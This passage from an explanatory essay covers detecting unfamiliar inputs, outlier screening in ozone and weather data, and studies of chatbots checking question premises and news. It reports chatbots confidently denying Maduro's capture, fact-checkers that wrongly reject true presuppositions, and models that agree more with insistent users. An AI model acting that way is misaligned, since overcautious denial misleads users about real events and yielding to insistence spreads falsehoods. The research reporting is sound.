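| Ordinary | 99,000 | 4,950 | 86.1% |
| New but valid | 900 | 720 | 12.5% |
| Hostile | 100 | 80 | 1.4% |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,750 | 100% |

Only 80 of the 5,750 flagged inputs are hostile. A flag does raise the probability that an input is hostile, from 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. But a system that discards everything flagged rejects 5,670 harmless inputs to stop 80 attacks, and still lets 20 attacks through. Discarding all flagged inputs is worthwhile only if accepting a hostile input does at least about 71 times as much harm as rejecting a harmless one.

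The system loses 80 per cent of the 900 new but valid inputs, compared with 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Among unusual inputs, a flag is no evidence of hostility (its likelihood ratio is 1), because valid inputs outnumber hostile ones by nine to one both before the detector runs and among those it flags.

A better detector of the same kind would reject more surprising but true inputs. A perfect one, with an AUROC of 100 per cent, would flag all 1,000 unusual inputs and nothing else. It would catch every attack, but a system that discarded the flagged inputs would also lose all 900 that were new but valid. This detector would get a perfect score on the usual benchmarks, because they count every flagged unfamiliar input as a success.

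Human review would recover the valid inputs, but checking 5,750 flags at two minutes each would take about 190 hours. The perfect detector would cut that to about 33 hours, so better detection does help when people review the flagged inputs.

### When unfamiliar inputs look familiar

Real detectors are far from perfect even at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues argue that minor adjustments can't fix this, because a classifier learns only what helps it choose among its own labels. A classifier trained to separate cars from trucks doesn't need features that distinguish dogs from trucks, so its features may place a dog firmly among the trucks. A score based on features measures whether an input's features are far from those of earlier inputs, and a score based on logits measures whether the choice of label is uncertain. Neither score measures whether the input comes from a different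 source.

In one demonstration, the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7 per cent, barely above chance.

In a larger test, Li and colleagues used four networks trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. To measure how well the networks' features could distinguish familiar from unfamiliar pictures, they trained a second classifier on the features of both. A real detector can't be trained this way because its designers don't have the unfamiliar pictures in advance. Even this "oracle" couldn't cleanly separate the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong because their oracle was a linear classifier and a more flexible one might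 separate more.

They also gave the Mahalanobis score an unfair advantage by keeping only the combinations of features that best detected a particular set of unfamiliar pictures. This raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked for one set made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

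Scores based on logits wrongly flagged some familiar images and missed unfamiliar ones. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects and could correctly take several labels, which makes the classifier uncertain. The AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar ones was about 60 per cent. The classifier was also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of its classes, as it was about familiar photographs. Across 14 networks, the average FPR@95 was above 60 per cent, so a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar pictures also accepted most unfamiliar ones.

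The same researchers also tested text, using a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Filtering by the model's confidence missed more than 90 per cent of the examples from two other collections, SNLI and QNLI. SNLI contains the same kind of sentence pairs with the same three labels, so accepting them may have been right. The misses on QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may contain the answer, are better evidence of a failure.

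Detection improves only slowly as networks get larger. The largest network Li and colleagues tested, trained on internet-scale image data, still had what they call an irreducible error of more than 5 per cent on a hard test set. Adding an "anything else" label worked only for new inputs that resembled the examples given for that label. In one experiment, a network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters and mice.

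Another remedy, *outlier exposure*, trains the classifier to be uncertain about a set of unfamiliar pictures. In an experiment with small photographs, this improved detection of most new classes but cut the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions by more than 10 per cent. The network had become less confident about unfamiliar pictures in general, including some that it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

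### The best possible score and what it requires

There is a best possible score. Suppose ordinary inputs come from a distribution with density *p*ᵢₙ(*x*) and unfamiliar ones from a distribution with density *p*ₒᵤₜ(*x*). Paplhám and colleagues point out that the optimum is the likelihood ratio:

*S*(*x*) = *p*ₒᵤₜ(*x*) / *p*ᵢₙ(*x*)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs while flagging the same share of ordinary ones.

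A measure of rarity uses only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an input is among ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues show how this differs from using the full ratio with two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary inputs centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. Among ordinary inputs, a value of −3 is about 29 times less common than a value of 1.5, so a detector that flags rarity would flag −3 first. But the unfamiliar source produces −3 even more rarely. The likelihood ratio is about 1 to 3,000 at −3 and 2.7 to 1 at 1.5, so −3 is almost certainly ordinary, while 1.5 deserves suspicion. Similarly, a true report of an extraordinary event can be unlike almost anything before it and still be less likely to come from a forger than from an honest source.

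The numerator is hard to estimate because designers have plenty of ordinary inputs but seldom a fair sample of what will turn up later. If the aim is to stop attacks, they also need to compare how often attackers and honest sources, including those reporting something new, produce a given unfamiliar input. They can't estimate that ratio from ordinary inputs alone.

A method's success at spotting unfamiliar inputs is also a poor guide to how well it finds a model's avoidable mistakes. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on photographs, each labelled by about fifty people. They measured *regret*, the extra error a model makes compared with the best possible predictor, which they estimated from the spread of the human labels. The methods' rankings on detecting unfamiliar pictures and on finding high regret were almost unrelated. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings,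 was 0.18 for unfamiliar pictures similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. On a collection of faces labelled by age, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47, so the mismatch varies with the task.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studied when a detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from ordinary examples alone. Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns *uniform* learning, in which a fixed number of examples guarantees a given accuracy whatever the true distributions are. It shows that uniform learning is impossible when the possible situations are too varied, meaning that there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs for which every split into familiar and unfamiliar occurs in some possible situation. The theorem also assumes that inputs within each region may occur with any frequencies.

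Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. This holds even if the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown distribution, which they call *non-uniform* learning. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries, so an input just beyond the known examples could lie on either side.

Detection becomes possible under stronger assumptions. If a gap of known width separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, the detector can treat anything within that distance of a familiar example as familiar, and enough examples eventually cover nearly all familiar inputs. If the familiar region is also limited in size, uniform learning becomes possible. Assumptions about how smoothly the frequencies of inputs change can also help. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real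 data and benchmarks have properties like these. But attackers have an incentive to remove the gap, because a forged news page works best when it closely resembles a real one.

### Known objects in new conditions

Researchers call a new kind of object a *semantic shift* and a known kind of object in changed conditions a *covariate shift*. For a classifier trained on photographs of dogs, a giraffe is a semantic shift, and a blurred photograph or a drawing of a dog is a covariate shift. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work aims to flag only semantic shifts, though some researchers also want detectors to reject covariate shifts because they often make classifiers less accurate.

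*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced a test that includes both. A good detector should flag the giraffe and accept the drawing of the dog. This test is closer to the problem of surprising news than the standard one, because it penalises detectors for rejecting valid inputs just because they look different.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet by adding corrupted photographs, artistic versions and a newly collected set of pictures to the images that count as familiar. For most methods, the AUROC on the harder unfamiliar pictures fell by more than 10 per cent.

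| Score or method | AUROC, standard test | AUROC, full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 60.8% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% |

MOS, which arranges labels in a two-level hierarchy, fell the least. Training on deliberately varied pictures raised the score of SHE, a method that compares an input's features with stored patterns for each class, from 61.2 to 69.7 per cent.

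The averages understate the problem because the familiar side of the test still includes 45,000 unaltered photographs alongside about 50,000 changed ones. The overall AUROC for the maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0 to 60.8 per cent, which implies an AUROC of about 47 per cent on the changed photographs alone. This method therefore rated known objects in new conditions as slightly more unfamiliar, on the whole, than objects the classifier had never learned.

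The classifier's accuracy fell from 76 per cent on the unaltered photographs to 54 per cent on the mixture, which implies that it labelled only about a third of the changed pictures correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which found that every detector it tested reacted to changed conditions, argues that a detector shouldn't be penalised for rejecting a picture that the classifier would have mislabelled. This is a reasonable defence of the detectors if a flag means only that the label is unreliable, but it doesn't justify treating the picture itself as alien or fake.

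### The Antarctic ozone readings

Automated screening of measurements is much older than these detectors, and its failures have been documented for longer. OzDASL's *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a page for statistics teachers, notes that people often tell the story of the ozone hole as a warning about how to treat outliers. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who couldn't remember where he had first heard the popular version, retold it in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). In that version, NASA had enough satellite data to discover the hole first, but its software used robust statistical methods that suppressed the unusually low readings. NASA looked again and found the hole in its records only after British and Japanese scientists published their findings.

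RealClimate (2017), a site run by climate scientists, calls a similar version "mostly true, but not quite". NASA's software did set a quality flag on any reading below 180 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 millimetres thick. Before 1983, nobody had observed a value below 200. The screen was a simple fixed limit, set a little below anything on record.

The flag also left the readings in the archive. Joseph Farman and colleagues brought the hole to wide scientific attention in May 1985, using ground measurements. By August, according to Gizmodo's *Our first view of the depleting ozone layer*, the NASA scientist Pawan Bhartia was showing a satellite map of it at a meeting in Prague. That map would have been impossible if the software had deleted the low values. A formal NASA paper followed in 1986. Bhartia (2018) describes the role of the satellite data both before and after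 Farman's paper, which the popular version reduces to a belated search.

Given the record up to then, the limit of 180 was a sensible guess for judging a single reading, but a poor way to judge many readings at once. Random faults should scatter flags across the globe and the calendar, whereas those from the ozone hole clustered over one region in one season. Such a cluster could still come from a systematic instrument fault, but it calls for an investigation. Keeping flagged values and counting where and when they occur makes that possible.

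### Storm readings that contradicted the forecast

Weather centres face the same choice every few hours. They estimate the current state of the atmosphere (the *analysis*) by combining a short-range forecast with new observations. They first compare each observation with the forecast and reject it if the two differ too much. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, report that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) typically rejected a surface pressure reading that differed from the forecast by more than about 4 hectopascals (hPa). That was usually sensible, but near the centre of a violent storm the forecast itself can be wrong by more than that.

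Two such storms, Lothar and Martin, struck Europe on 26 and 27 December 1999. The lowest pressure reading during Lothar was 962.4 hPa. ECMWF's later reconstruction, which used the old screening rules, rejected the stations with the lowest readings and put the minimum at 978.0 hPa. For Martin, the same rules rejected most of the pressure readings near the storm's centre, although an analysis by hand showed that every French observation was correct. The reconstruction made the storm too weak and placed it too far east. According to ECMWF slides, neighbouring stations supported the lowest reading. The screening rules compared each station with the forecast and did not take into account whether the stations agreed with one another.

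The old method treated large outliers as gross errors that carried no information. Tavolato and Isaksen examined 18 months of differences between observations and forecasts and found this a poor assumption for almost every kind of instrument. Some outliers were gross errors, such as the above-freezing temperatures that some Chinese aircraft reported with a minus sign in spring 2007. Such faults tend to affect everything a source sends, so staff can find them through monitoring and block the source. Most of the remaining outliers contained useful information.

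ECMWF therefore adopted the *Huber norm*, a penalty for disagreement between the analysis and an observation, which the statistician Peter Huber developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Let *d* be the disagreement in standard deviations and *c* a chosen transition point:

penalty = *d*² if |*d*| ≤ *c*

penalty = 2*c*|*d*| − *c*² if |*d*| > *c*

The analysis is the state with the lowest total penalty. With a purely squared penalty, an observation's pull on the analysis grows in proportion to its distance, so one wildly wrong reading can ruin the result. With the Huber norm, the pull grows until the distance reaches *c* and then stays constant. With the old method, the pull dropped almost to zero at large distances, as it does under a heavy-tailed error distribution.

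A simplified example shows why a constant pull is useful. Suppose the forecast is 0, one or more stations report 10, and the forecast's error and each station's error have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the resulting estimates for *c* = 1.

| Stations reporting 10 | Squared penalty | Huber norm | Reject beyond 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 0 |
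| 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |

A single station moves the Huber estimate only slightly, which limits the error if that station is faulty. Nine agreeing stations move the estimate as far as they would under the squared penalty. Under the rejection rule, the stations have no effect however many agree, because the software compares each one with the forecast separately and discards it.

The limited pull made it safe for ECMWF to relax the first check, raising its rejection limit from around 5 standard deviations to around 15. The higher limit still excludes absurd values, such as a temperature of absolute zero. ECMWF has used the new method since September 2009. When Tavolato and Isaksen reran the storm Martin with it, every pressure station kept at least 16 per cent of its normal weight, and the storm's centre moved west to match the observations. For the storm Lothar, the minimum pressure fell only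 from 978.0 to 976.9 hPa. A finer grid lowered it to 974.3 hPa, still about 12 hPa above the lowest reading, so screening accounted for only part of the error.

Over three ordinary months in 2008, the change slightly improved forecasts in the northern hemisphere and made no difference in the southern. It helped most in unusual situations. In June 2008, ECMWF's five-day forecast for Europe failed badly after the old rules rejected balloon and aircraft readings over North America, most of them just outside the limits. Including those readings improved the forecast drastically.

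Relaxing the limits also let in bad data. An isolated Antarctic station reported pressure every hour with a nearly constant error of 18 hPa, probably because someone had recorded its altitude wrongly. At first the relaxed check rejected almost all its readings. Then the gap between the forecast and the readings narrowed slightly, and a few were accepted, each with a small weight. Because they all had the same error, their effects added up. Each new forecast started closer to the false value, so the next readings were more likely to be accepted. After a few cycles the forecast had moved about 8 hPa towards the station's readings.

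A separate program for correcting biased stations then removed only half the error, because the rest was already in the forecast. Tavolato and Isaksen noticed the fault only because they had a second analysis for comparison. They fixed it by letting the correction program handle larger errors, so it could adjust the station's readings before they distorted the forecast. The station's reports repeated the same error every hour, but the Huber norm treated them as independent because it limits the influence of each report separately.

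## Deciding whether to search and whether to accept the question

ECMWF's old screening rules discarded correct readings because they compared them with incorrect forecasts. A chatbot can make a similar mistake with a question. If someone asks why an event happened and the event isn't in the model's memory, the system has to decide whether to look it up and whether to accept the question as asked. It can get both decisions wrong before reading any reports about the event.

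### The replies about Maduro

Brian Barrett, Wired's executive editor, asked several chatbots about the raid on 3 January 2026. His question evidently assumed the capture had happened, because Perplexity objected to the question's "premise". According to Marcus, reputable news organisations had already reported the capture, yet ChatGPT and Perplexity denied it, unlike Claude and Google's chatbot.

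ChatGPT's reply also said that someone might have come to believe in the capture because of sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or confusion between military action and sanctions or criminal charges. Perplexity's reply claimed that no credible reporting or official records supported the story, and added that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". CJR concedes that this last statement was technically accurate, because it carried a date. But it did not answer a question about January, since records that end before an event are not evidence against it. Those records justified only a reply that the latest information was some weeks old and that somebody should check.

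CJR believes that Perplexity's "likely fraud" flag reduced the computing resources for the question. If it did, that policy does the opposite of what surprising news requires. Checking is most useful when the answer is both uncertain and important, and a screen that gives fewer resources to odd-looking questions withholds checks from many of the questions that need them. CJR says only that something about the wording or context triggered the flag.

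The wrong answers didn't last. ChatGPT no longer had the problem when Marcus tried it a couple of hours later. Within a few days of the raid, the Indian news site Republic World (2026) put one set of questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok and found most of them accurate. ChatGPT's correct answer two days after the raid came in a test by the Tow Center, the Columbia University research centre behind the CJR article.

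### Expected behaviour or product defect

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model has no information about events after its knowledge cutoff, and urged readers to remember that these tools are often out of date. The Tow Center argues that if the cutoff were the real constraint, ChatGPT would have given outdated answers every time, and it didn't. It blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search based on the question, and Perplexity advertises content drawn from the web in real time. In the Tow Center's view, a company that sells this feature but fails to switch it on for a plain question about current events has shipped a defective product.

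Another explanation for the quick recovery, from Marcus, is that OpenAI's staff had patched this particular problem by hand. CJR's argument makes retraining unlikely but doesn't rule out a patch, and without a log nobody outside OpenAI can tell a patch from a routing decision that happened to go differently. Either way, OpenAI could have prevented the error without a new model, which favours the Tow Center's reading. The cutoff explains why the model had no record of the raid, but not why the system answered without searching or why its reply was so certain.

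Chatbots have similarly denied two other events. After a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, some told users that he was alive. Some also denied that Mark Carney, who took office in March 2025, was prime minister of Canada. The replies alone don't show whether the system searched, so the cause is not established in either case. An old training cutoff could easily explain the denial about Carney. In the hours after Kirk's death, a system that did search could also have found conflicting posts.

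### How much a search adds

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured what chatbots gain from searching. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, for a total of 2,100. Six chatbots answered the questions with web search, typically within 24 hours of the articles' publication. All six had training cutoffs well before the events.

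Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 per cent right, Grok 4 95.0, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 and GPT-5 85.0. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79.3 per cent, often because the search returned English pages with different details.

When the researchers switched search off for the North American questions, accuracy fell from between 89 and 97 per cent to between 51 and 61 per cent. Grok 4 had the largest drop, with its errors rising from 0.8 to 12.2 a day out of 25 questions. The models still scored far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. A model that could recall or infer 46 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57 per cent. Many news stories concern people and disputes already covered in a model's training data, which may make it harder for the model to detect when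 that data isn't enough to answer a question.

These results are better evidence about the quality of searches than about the decision to search. Each question stated the day's date and the instructions asked for citations, both of which make a search more likely, although some models doubt even a date that the user supplies. A casual user usually provides neither. The answer options also raised accuracy, which dropped from 86.9 per cent to about 71 per cent in a one-day check when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

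Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause and attributed 71.5 per cent of them to retrieval. In 38.8 per cent of the wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in 32.7 per cent it had found a related source with different details. When GPT-5 was asked how many people the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir, it found articles that put the number at 50,000, whereas the BBC reported about 180,000. The lower figure may have come from earlier in the floods. If so, an old report displaced a newer and more surprising one even though no screen had rejected it.

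Chatbots overrode what they had retrieved with their own reasoning or prior beliefs in 8.2 per cent of the errors (123 cases, or about 1 per cent of all 12,600 answers). Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share, at 21.2 per cent of its errors. These shares are approximate, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5 per cent of the errors. Some departures from the source were defensible. One BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles. The usual figure is 4,096 kilometres, which matched a different answer option. Suzgun and colleagues counted only the article's version as correct.

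The low figure for overriding is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots refuse to believe extraordinary news. The questions came from two ordinary weeks of news, and all five answer options assumed the event had happened, so a chatbot that thought it hadn't still had to choose one of them.

### Checking what a question assumes

Accepting every question as asked would be a mistake as well. One test item reads "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?", and a system that supplies a year has failed. The usual remedy is to check a question's presuppositions before answering it. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, trace the standard design to work by Najoung Kim and colleagues in 2021. It has three steps:

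1. A model lists what the question assumes. "Why did the minister resign?" assumes that there is a minister and that she resigned.
2. A fact-checker, which may be the same model, judges each item true or false, using retrieved documents or its own memory.
3. If every item passes, the model answers. If one fails, the software tells the model that the question contains a false assumption and instructs it to correct the user.

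If the second step makes a mistake, the third step instructs the model to act on it. In the prompts that Wang and colleagues published, the fact-checker must return only "true" or "false", so it cannot report that the evidence is missing. If the minister resigned an hour ago and no document mentions it, the fact-checker will probably return "false", and the model will then explain to the user that she is still in office. Perplexity's reply about Maduro resembles the output of such a process, though there is no evidence that Perplexity uses one.

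### What it costs to catch false presuppositions

Researchers have mostly judged these methods by how many false presuppositions they catch. Wang and colleagues also measured what happens to questions with nothing wrong with them. They used four collections of questions:

- *(QA)²* consists of real search-engine queries.
- *CREPE* comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.
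- *SynQA2* pairs true and false versions of questions generated from the database Wikidata.
- *Cancer-Myth* contains questions based on common myths about cancer, which a language model wrote and physicians verified.

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash and small open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. In the simplest method, they asked the question directly. In others, they told the model to look for errors first, asked it whether the question contained a false assumption, or ran the three-step check. They also tried tuning the instructions automatically, training the models further, and switching off parts of the network that earlier work had linked to such errors. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5. A 5 meant a clear and accurate correction if the question contained a false assumption, or a direct answer with no needless doubt if the question was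 sound.

In almost every setting, methods that did better on questions with false assumptions did worse on questions with true ones. Asking the question directly worked best when the assumptions were true, but it rarely corrected false ones. Asking the model to identify false assumptions was among the best methods for catching them, but it tended to do worst on questions whose assumptions were true.

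Which method is preferable overall depends on how common false presuppositions are. Some benchmarks contain nothing else. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false presuppositions in about 13 per cent. They then weighted the two scores accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × *F* + 0.87 × *T*

Here *F* is the average score on questions with false presuppositions and *T* is the average on sound ones. A method that loses one point on *T* would have to gain 6.7 points on *F* to compensate, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. By this measure, direct questioning was the best method and identifying false assumptions was the worst on all four benchmarks.

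With a sample of only 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 21 per cent. Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in fields such as medicine, where the people asking know less. The formula also gives both errors equal weight, and the balance shifts if one is more harmful than the other. Leaving a cancer patient's false belief uncorrected might well be worse than annoying seven others with unneeded doubts.

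To find the weak point, the researchers tested the second step alone by giving the fact-checkers correct lists of presuppositions. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is illustrative and applies the 13 per cent rate as if each question had one presupposition.

| Benchmark | Model and evidence | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions rejected | Share of rejections that hit true ones |
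|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | 93% | 67% | 83% |
| Cancer-Myth | Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 69% | 83% |
| Cancer-Myth | Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94% | 58% | 80% |
| Cancer-Myth | Gemma 4 E4B, all documents | 61% | 63% | 87% |
| SynQA2 | Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | 92% | 26% | 65% |
| SynQA2 | Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 94% | 24% | 63% |
| SynQA2 | Gemini 3 Flash, all documents and reasoning | 97% | 49% | 77% |
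| SynQA2 | Gemma 4 E4B, no documents | 98% | 91% | 86% |

In the first row, 130 of 1,000 presuppositions are false and 870 are true. Gemini rejects about 121 of the false ones and 585 of the true ones, so 585 of its 706 rejections, or 83 per cent, are mistakes. With web search on SynQA2, it rejects about 122 false and 206 true ones, so 63 per cent of its rejections are mistakes. Wrongly rejecting at least one presupposition is more likely when a question has several. If a question has two true presuppositions and the fact-checker has an independent 24 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each, it has a 42 per cent chance of rejecting at least one.

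When Gemini rejects a presupposition on Cancer-Myth, that is weak evidence that the presupposition is false, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. On SynQA2 with web search, the ratio is about 4. Gemma, given all the documents on Cancer-Myth, rejected true and false presuppositions at nearly the same rate, so its rejections were almost no evidence of falsehood. This may be partly because long inputs sometimes led the smaller models to produce gibberish.

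Gemini could tell true presuppositions from false ones better than its verdicts suggest, but its threshold for answering "false" was too low. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, its sensitivity on Cancer-Myth without documents is about 1.0, which is modest but above chance. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, it would reject about 70 per cent of false presuppositions and 30 per cent of true ones, instead of 93 and 67 per cent.

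Wang and colleagues conclude that the fact-checkers reject claims they can't prove, which would explain why extra documents sometimes hurt. On SynQA2, Gemini accepted 74 per cent of true presuppositions with no documents and 66 per cent with all the collected Wikipedia pages. A page can leave out a fact without contradicting it, and a checker that treats the omission as disproof will reject more claims when it is given more pages. Web search, which could look for the fact itself, did slightly better than memory on SynQA2 but not on Cancer-Myth. None of these four collections was designed around breaking news, where the supporting page may be an hour old or not yet written.

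### Whether reasoning helps

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. In the Cancer-Myth and SynQA2 tests, turning this on did not make Gemini better at accepting true presuppositions, and usually made it worse. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, using about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five queries, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that cites evidence for it. They counted a reply as accurate if it agreed with a true claim or disagreed with a false one.

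Reasoning raised overall accuracy by between 2 and 11 percentage points, but not always by making models better at telling true claims from false ones. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, rose from 54.7 to 67.2 per cent on false claims but fell from 76.8 to 69.8 on true ones, so much of its gain came from disagreeing or holding back more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, from 71.6 to 73.2 per cent on false claims and from 70.4 to 82.8 on true ones. Testing only false claims would have made Qwen's improvement look much larger than Gemini's.

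Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of false claims. They also agreed more often as the wording grew more insistent, whether or not the claim was true. Insistence is a poor guide to truth, since people can be equally sure of a real coup and an invented one. Models may therefore challenge a user who asks cautiously about a surprising event more often than one who demands an article about it, although the evidence is the same.

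Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies that wrongly supported false claims and found expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning behind 57 per cent of them, though the final answers were often confident. A system that acted on such doubts, for instance by searching, might have caught some of the errors.

### False presuppositions in questions about the news

Suzgun and colleagues also tested whether chatbots notice mistakes in questions about current events. They took real news stories from four days and changed one detail in each question. Each question had six options, and the last let the chatbot decline to pick an answer, with wording such as "Insufficient information to answer". In one question, the chatbots read that all nine people missing after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were dead, and then had to identify who made up the group of six survivors. One option repeated the BBC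 article's description of the victims.

The researchers separately recorded whether each chatbot pointed out or corrected the error in its reasoning and whether it chose the right option. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two members of the team, gives both figures for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Chatbot | Correct in the main test | Errors noticed | Correct on altered questions |
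|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |

Suzgun and colleagues argue that noticing a false presupposition and recovering the right answer are partly separate skills, although four chatbots are too few to be sure. Gemini 3 Pro was best at noticing false presuppositions but came second in accuracy to Grok 4, which noticed fewer. The researchers attribute Grok 4's accuracy to its strong retrieval. Claude often noticed the problem but still picked a wrong option. GPT-5 chose the right option barely more often than the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

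The scoring may explain some of the gap. One altered question said that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. His father, the civil-rights leader, was the one who had died, and the father's birth name, Jesse Louis Burns, was among the options. The expected answer was "None of the above". A chatbot that gave the father's birth name would have helped most people but been marked wrong. In an open conversation, it could have corrected the mistake and answered the question in the same reply.

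Every question in this test contained an error, so a chatbot that always chose the sixth option, rejecting the question, would have scored 100 per cent. The main test had no such option, so neither test could measure how often chatbots reject questions needlessly. The two tests show how often chatbots accept a false detail, but not whether the chatbots that resist best would also dismiss a true report of something extraordinary. To measure that, the researchers would have to mix altered questions with unaltered ones about improbable events and include the option to reject in all of them.

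### How readers respond to a mistaken denial

The harm from a wrongful rejection depends partly on whether people believe the rejection. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested this with ChatGPT 3.5, which is now long out of date. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT or by people. Part of the sample said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

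ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. It called three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts overall accuracy at 52 per cent. Labelling every headline false would have given an accuracy of 50 per cent.

Participants who saw ChatGPT's verdicts were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the four true headlines it had labeled false. They were also about 9 points more likely to believe the false headlines it was unsure about. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mainly because people believed more of the true ones.

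Such systems are now in everyday use. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports about 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users made to the Grok and Perplexity accounts on the platform between February and September 2025. The two gave opposite verdicts on 13.6 per cent of the posts that both had rated. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 per cent of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface matched the humans more closely than the account on X did. As with ChatGPT and Maduro, performance depended on the company's setup of the product as well as on the model.

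*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two newer experiments with 705 Americans and a GPT-5.1 chatbot that could search the web. The chatbot had left-leaning and right-leaning versions. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each with the chatbot, and rated them again. The chatbot judged between 80 and 91 per cent of the true headlines correctly, far more than ChatGPT 3.5 did.

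| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Wrong verdicts on true headlines lowered trust about as much as correct ones raised it. On those figures, a chatbot that always says "true" or "false" does more good than harm to true news if it judges slightly more than half of it correctly, which this chatbot easily did. But wrongly rejecting a true headline changed trust at least twice as much as wrongly endorsing a false one. The chatbot made few errors, so the estimates for its wrong verdicts are less certain than those for its correct ones.

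An "unverifiable" verdict on a true headline lowered trust by 0.63 in the first study but raised it by 0.19 in the second, so it is unclear whether readers take such a verdict as a warning or simply as a lack of information. The chatbot's political leaning made little difference. People updated their trust even when they saw the chatbot as politically distant from themselves.

The study by He and colleagues found a larger benefit than the one by DeVerna and colleagues, most likely because its chatbot was right far more often. The researchers also told the chatbot to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and fact-checkers had already examined the stories behind all of the false headlines and 38 per cent of the true ones. A system lacks this help in the first hours of a story. On the morning after the Maduro raid, a chatbot could have found news reports but probably few finished fact-checks.

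## Weighting sources and screening out planted documents

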